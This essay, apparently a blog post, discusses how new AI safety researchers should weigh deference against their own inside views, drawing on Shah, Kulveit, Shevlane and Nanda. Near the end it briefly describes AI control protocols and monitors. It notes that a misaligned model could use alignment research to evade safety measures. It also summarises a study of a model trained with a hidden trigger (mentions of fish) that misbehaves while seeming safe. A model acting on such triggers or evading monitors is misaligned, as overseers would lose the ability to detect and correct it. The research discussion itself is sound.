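Shah's FAQ gives two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. First, junior researchers should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects, and gain conviction over time. "I very rarely see a first year's research intuitions beat a professor's," he writes, though he has seen it more often from the fourth year onwards. Second, anyone who wants to advance human knowledge needs a detailed inside view, which means understanding the arguments and coming to their own conclusion. The alternative is an outside view, where they defer to some aggregate of experts. (Forecasters use the terms differently, and their outside view starts from how often similar things have happened before.) Shah quoted both passages in the comments on a forum post by Toby Shevlane, who was then finishing a PhD in AI governance.

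Shah takes no side in the long-running argument over which kind of view is more often correct, because he thinks the question is mostly irrelevant to doing good research. A researcher wants to find out something that no expert knows yet, so there is nobody to defer to on the central question. Deference doesn't settle the small decisions either. A student whose advisor thinks image classifiers should be more reliable still has to choose whether to study deliberate tampering or bad weather, and the advisor's general opinion won't help much.

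Shah prefers that newcomers defer to experts for about three years and then trust their own intuitions. During those years, they develop an inside view while working on projects that someone with better judgement helped them choose.

### Alice and Bob

The FAQ gives an example of when a newcomer should ignore an expert. Bob wants to get into alignment and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She says it is probably robustness, which is a neural network's ability to keep working on unfamiliar inputs, including ones designed to fool it. Shah thinks Bob should then spend some time working out how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI. Bob might end up preferring impact regularization, which penalises an AI system for causing large changes that its task doesn't require. For example, an agent told to free up disk space would lose points for deleting the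 backups. Progress on robustness is probably not fifty times as valuable as progress on impact regularization, so Shah says Bob should work on the one he understands.

This can be right even if Alice is the better judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice is right, in which case a unit of progress is worth 3 in robustness and 1 in impact regularization. There is a 20% chance that he is right, in which case the values are 1 and 2. Because he understands impact regularization, he would make five times as much progress on it as on robustness.

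| Area | Value if Alice is right | Value if Bob is right | Average value | Bob's progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Impact regularization | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 5 | 6.0 |

Bob should follow his own judgment here if understanding the work makes him more than about 2.2 times as productive. If robustness were worth 50 instead of 3, understanding the work would have to make him more than 33 times as productive, so he should probably do what Alice says.

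The ratio would be infinite if one of the research areas were worth nothing, but Bob would have to be very sure of this. Suppose robustness is worth 3 and impact regularization is worth either 1 or nothing. Bob would have to be 94% sure that impact regularization is worth nothing for their average values to differ fiftyfold.

A reader of the FAQ was confused by the example, since Bob is a beginner and beginners are supposed to defer. Shah replied that Alice gives Bob only about five minutes, whereas the senior researchers in Shevlane's post spend several hours in total giving feedback. He would disagree with a beginner who took a project idea from a senior person and then worked on it without that person's continued feedback. The example's invented numbers are consistent with this reply, since Bob should choose robustness after all if Alice's supervision raised his progress on it from 1 to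 more than 2.3.

There is some evidence that quick opinions deserve little weight. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a language model had written. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and agreement rose to 68% among the preferences they felt strongly about. The 68% compares researchers from different pairs, so it doesn't just reflect people giving in to their partners. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

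The researchers compared proposals that often answered the same question, and judging between those may be harder than telling a professor's idea from a first-year student's. Still, Bob would probably learn more from Alice's reasons than from her ranking.

### Do beginners have bad ideas?

Shevlane estimated that 80–100% of a new researcher's project ideas are bad. He recommended writing down at least ten, asking someone senior to pick the best few, and noticing what makes experienced people curious. Early in his PhD, he spent a day cataloguing tweets about OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 instead of doing his planned work. His colleagues were surprisingly excited, so he turned it into a case study for his thesis. Later, he kept working on a paper about controlling access to AI models despite a lukewarm response to the idea, and people liked the draft. By then he felt he had learned enough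 to trust his own ideas a little more, much as Shah would predict.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that young researchers vary a lot, and that some have great ideas and should avoid adopting the taste of most senior researchers. He also thought the advice suited fields where senior people can divide a big problem into smaller ones and hand them out, but might not work in fields that still lack a shared framework.

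Shah disagreed. He guessed that more than 95% of incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley have bad ideas, and that over 80% of those who finish would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. When a commenter asked about the students who go on to do the best work, he guessed that more than 50% of them, and probably more than 80%, also start with bad ideas. Beginners often don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to achieve, or lack intuitions from hands-on experience. He thinks it is very hard to make up for this with clever reasoning.

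Kulveit estimated that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective programme, have generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university. Both men were guessing from experience of unusual groups, without survey data. But their guesses are closer than the argument suggests, since Kulveit's figure means that about four in five of these talented students don't have generally good ideas. Beginners also can't easily tell which group they are in because, as Shevlane points out, a bad idea feels great when you have it.

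Kulveit also argued that Shah's imagined survey used the wrong question, because students' ideas could improve during a PhD even if the students would have done better to defer less. He would ask graduates whether they wished they had spent more time on their seniors' ideas and less on their own. Shah agreed that this question was more relevant. But he noted that many students are too deferential throughout their PhDs and might correctly regret it, which wouldn't show that they should have ignored their advisors in the first year.

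The commenter who had asked about the best students worried that deferring might help most people but hold back the rare person with exceptional taste, such as a future Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told beginners to trust their intuitions, reasoning that people with bad intuitions won't become good researchers anyway. Shah thought this advice was wrong for beginners, and didn't see why even a future Hinton would do worse by deferring for three years first.

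Kulveit answered that three years is long enough to retrain someone's intuitions. He suggested that physicists could have laid much of the foundation of quantum computing far sooner. For decades, he said, students curious about what quantum mechanics means were told to "shut up and calculate". They learned to enjoy difficult integrals and to look down on simpler, deeper questions. He guessed that by their fourth year, many would have said in a survey that this change was progress.

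Shah called this a just-so story and said he didn't know enough about the field to judge it. He conceded that swapping your question for a more respectable one would be bad, and that people shouldn't defer when no relevant experts exist. Even then, he would consider doing a couple of years of research on something else before returning to the original question. He agreed that people should be picky about whom they listen to, and that his advice particularly suited AI students at Berkeley. He accepted that losing a driving question was a risk, though he couldn't imagine it happening to him. He would still "bet pretty strongly" against any particular beginner's intuition.

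They also disagreed about Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization*, often called the mesa-optimizers paper, which examines how a trained model might pursue a goal different from the one it was trained for. Kulveit offered it as an excellent early-career paper that hadn't followed Shevlane's formula. Shah thought it had, because he understood that the junior authors talked a lot with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere while writing it. They could both be right, since people can discuss an idea constantly with senior researchers without having got it from them. Kulveit's other example was John Wentworth's forum posts. Shah didn't know Wentworth's history, but said the posts would be a good counterexample if Wentworth had been a junior researcher at the time.

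Shah's bet on deference seems right for most beginners. But Kulveit has found a problem with asking students whether deference helped them, since someone whose research taste had got worse would probably report that it had improved. A student could guard against this by writing down the question that brought them into the field and rereading it each year.

### When the experts disagree

Advice to form an inside view can do harm if newcomers think they need one before they can start work in the field. Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, says he thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best. The anxiety almost made him give up. It helped to do three internships in a row, knowing that he could still go into finance afterwards. An OpenAI researcher also told him about starting without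 clear views and forming them gradually on the job.

Nanda doubts that thinking for yourself is the best way to reach the truth, because it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer. He values inside views mainly because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and because they guide the many small decisions in a project.

Shah imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. Overall, he should give each of them a 10% chance of being right. But he would get much more research done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views, so this is the better strategy even if only one of the ten is right.

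Nanda's conclusion depends on how much a newcomer must learn before contributing. Suppose he has ten years and ten agendas to choose from, one of which is correct. If he splits his time equally, he spends one year on the correct agenda. If he picks one agenda, he has a 10% chance of spending all ten years on the correct one, which also averages one year, so the strategies tie when there is nothing to learn first. If each agenda takes two years to learn, splitting the time produces nothing, while picking one produces 0.8 useful years on average. Most research does take time to learn, so Nanda's conclusion is plausible.

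A newcomer can defer to a researcher and still have an inside view, for example by working as if the researcher is right while privately thinking there is only a 10% chance of that. Nanda keeps track of both kinds of belief, partly because deference can make one person's opinion look like two, as when Bob works on something because Alice does, and Charlie joins because both of them do.

To learn someone's inside view, Nanda asks how exactly their research reduces the risk from AI, repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. Bob could do this in his five minutes with Alice. Nanda also suggests spending an hour writing out the case for working on AI safety, including every counterargument that comes to mind. But he warns against only reading and thinking, and suggests spending about 10% of working time on such questions in the long run. He thinks engineers and research assistants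 can do great work without a clear inside view, by following the advice of someone they trust. Shah's stricter requirement makes more sense for people who want to lead research.

### Research that companies will use

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said that outside researchers who want AI companies to use their work more or less immediately should ask someone at a company whether the project would be useful before starting it. He said that surprisingly few people do this, and that most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to talk.

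The project should produce either a solution or a way of measuring something, such as an evaluation. Shah thinks people should also do research that only improves understanding, but his team is unlikely to use it unless it concerns a core problem. A solution should be the simplest method that works, and should come with an estimate of how much computing power it needs and how much it would delay the model's replies. He would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved one safety measure without harming three others that it might plausibly have affected. Monitors, which check a model's behaviour for signs of trouble, are also relatively easy for a company to adopt. A method that needs changes in several parts of the system, run by different teams, is much harder to adopt.

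Redwood Research's work on AI control had helped Shah's team more than any other outside research. AI control aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood contributed a distinction between trusted and untrusted models and a way to compare protocols by safety and usefulness.

Asking a company first might lead a newcomer to drop a project that the company later wants. Shah's own example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, shows this risk. A year or two before the interview, Google DeepMind wasn't trying to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. By December 2025 it was trying, and Shah said it would definitely use research on defences.

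Expert opinion can also reverse. Shah recalled that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. By the time of the interview, the prevailing view was that developers should filter that research out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safety measures. A newcomer who understood the original argument could notice when it stopped applying.

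Shah's advice also reflects his team's planning horizon, which is usually three months to five years. He expects AI to improve fairly smoothly as computing power and labour increase, so he thinks researchers can mostly deal with problems as they approach. He considers it "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified every problem with superintelligence in advance. Someone who expects sudden jumps has more reason to work on problems that no company wants solved yet.

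If Shah had to change careers, he would build better scorecards of companies' safety practices, along the lines of Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, or work out how to speed up governance with AI. He worries that governments won't keep up if AI accelerates technical research. Neither project is technical alignment work, and a newcomer choosing only among the jobs in the FAQ might overlook both.

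### Can AI models choose the problems?

A newcomer without a mentor might ask a language model which ideas are good. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues found that this didn't work well. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for which experienced researchers had expressed strong opinions and clearly favored one proposal over the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

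*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested a narrower skill, planning the experiments that should follow a first result. It used four 2026 papers called *Model Spec Midtraining*, *Prefill Awareness*, *Alignment Pretraining* and *Conditional Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4.8 cut each paper down to its main finding. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI then tried to predict the missing experiments, with up to 64 proposals per attempt and four attempts each. Opus also judged the proposals, counting one as a match only if it changed or controlled the same thing as the original experiment. The table gives the results with 64 proposals.

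| Paper | Hidden findings | Best single model, average | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column leaves out two models for *Alignment Pretraining*, including the best one, because a faulty check suggested that they had memorised the paper. A commenter spotted the mistake, and a better check found no sign of memorisation.

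*Conditional Misalignment* was the hardest. Its main finding is that a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes can seem safe in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden findings concern inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples while asking for bad behaviour, so that it behaves well when nobody asks for it. No model connected the main finding to this technique. Even after the experimenters revealed one of the five findings, three models found the one most closely related to it in only about a quarter of 35 attempts, and never found the two deepest.

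The models' ideas weren't necessarily bad. One suggested having a tester who hadn't seen the data try to discover the trained model's trigger. That is a sensible experiment, but it scored nothing because it wasn't in the paper. The test therefore measures how well models predict what particular researchers did, which is only part of research taste. The commenter also worried that there were too few papers and attempts, and that better prompts might have improved the models' answers.

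AI has done better at research when ideas can be scored. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. A newcomer who picks a problem with a clear numerical target may therefore compete with agents that can try far more ideas. Designing a good measure may be a safer choice, and Shah says companies will use such measures.
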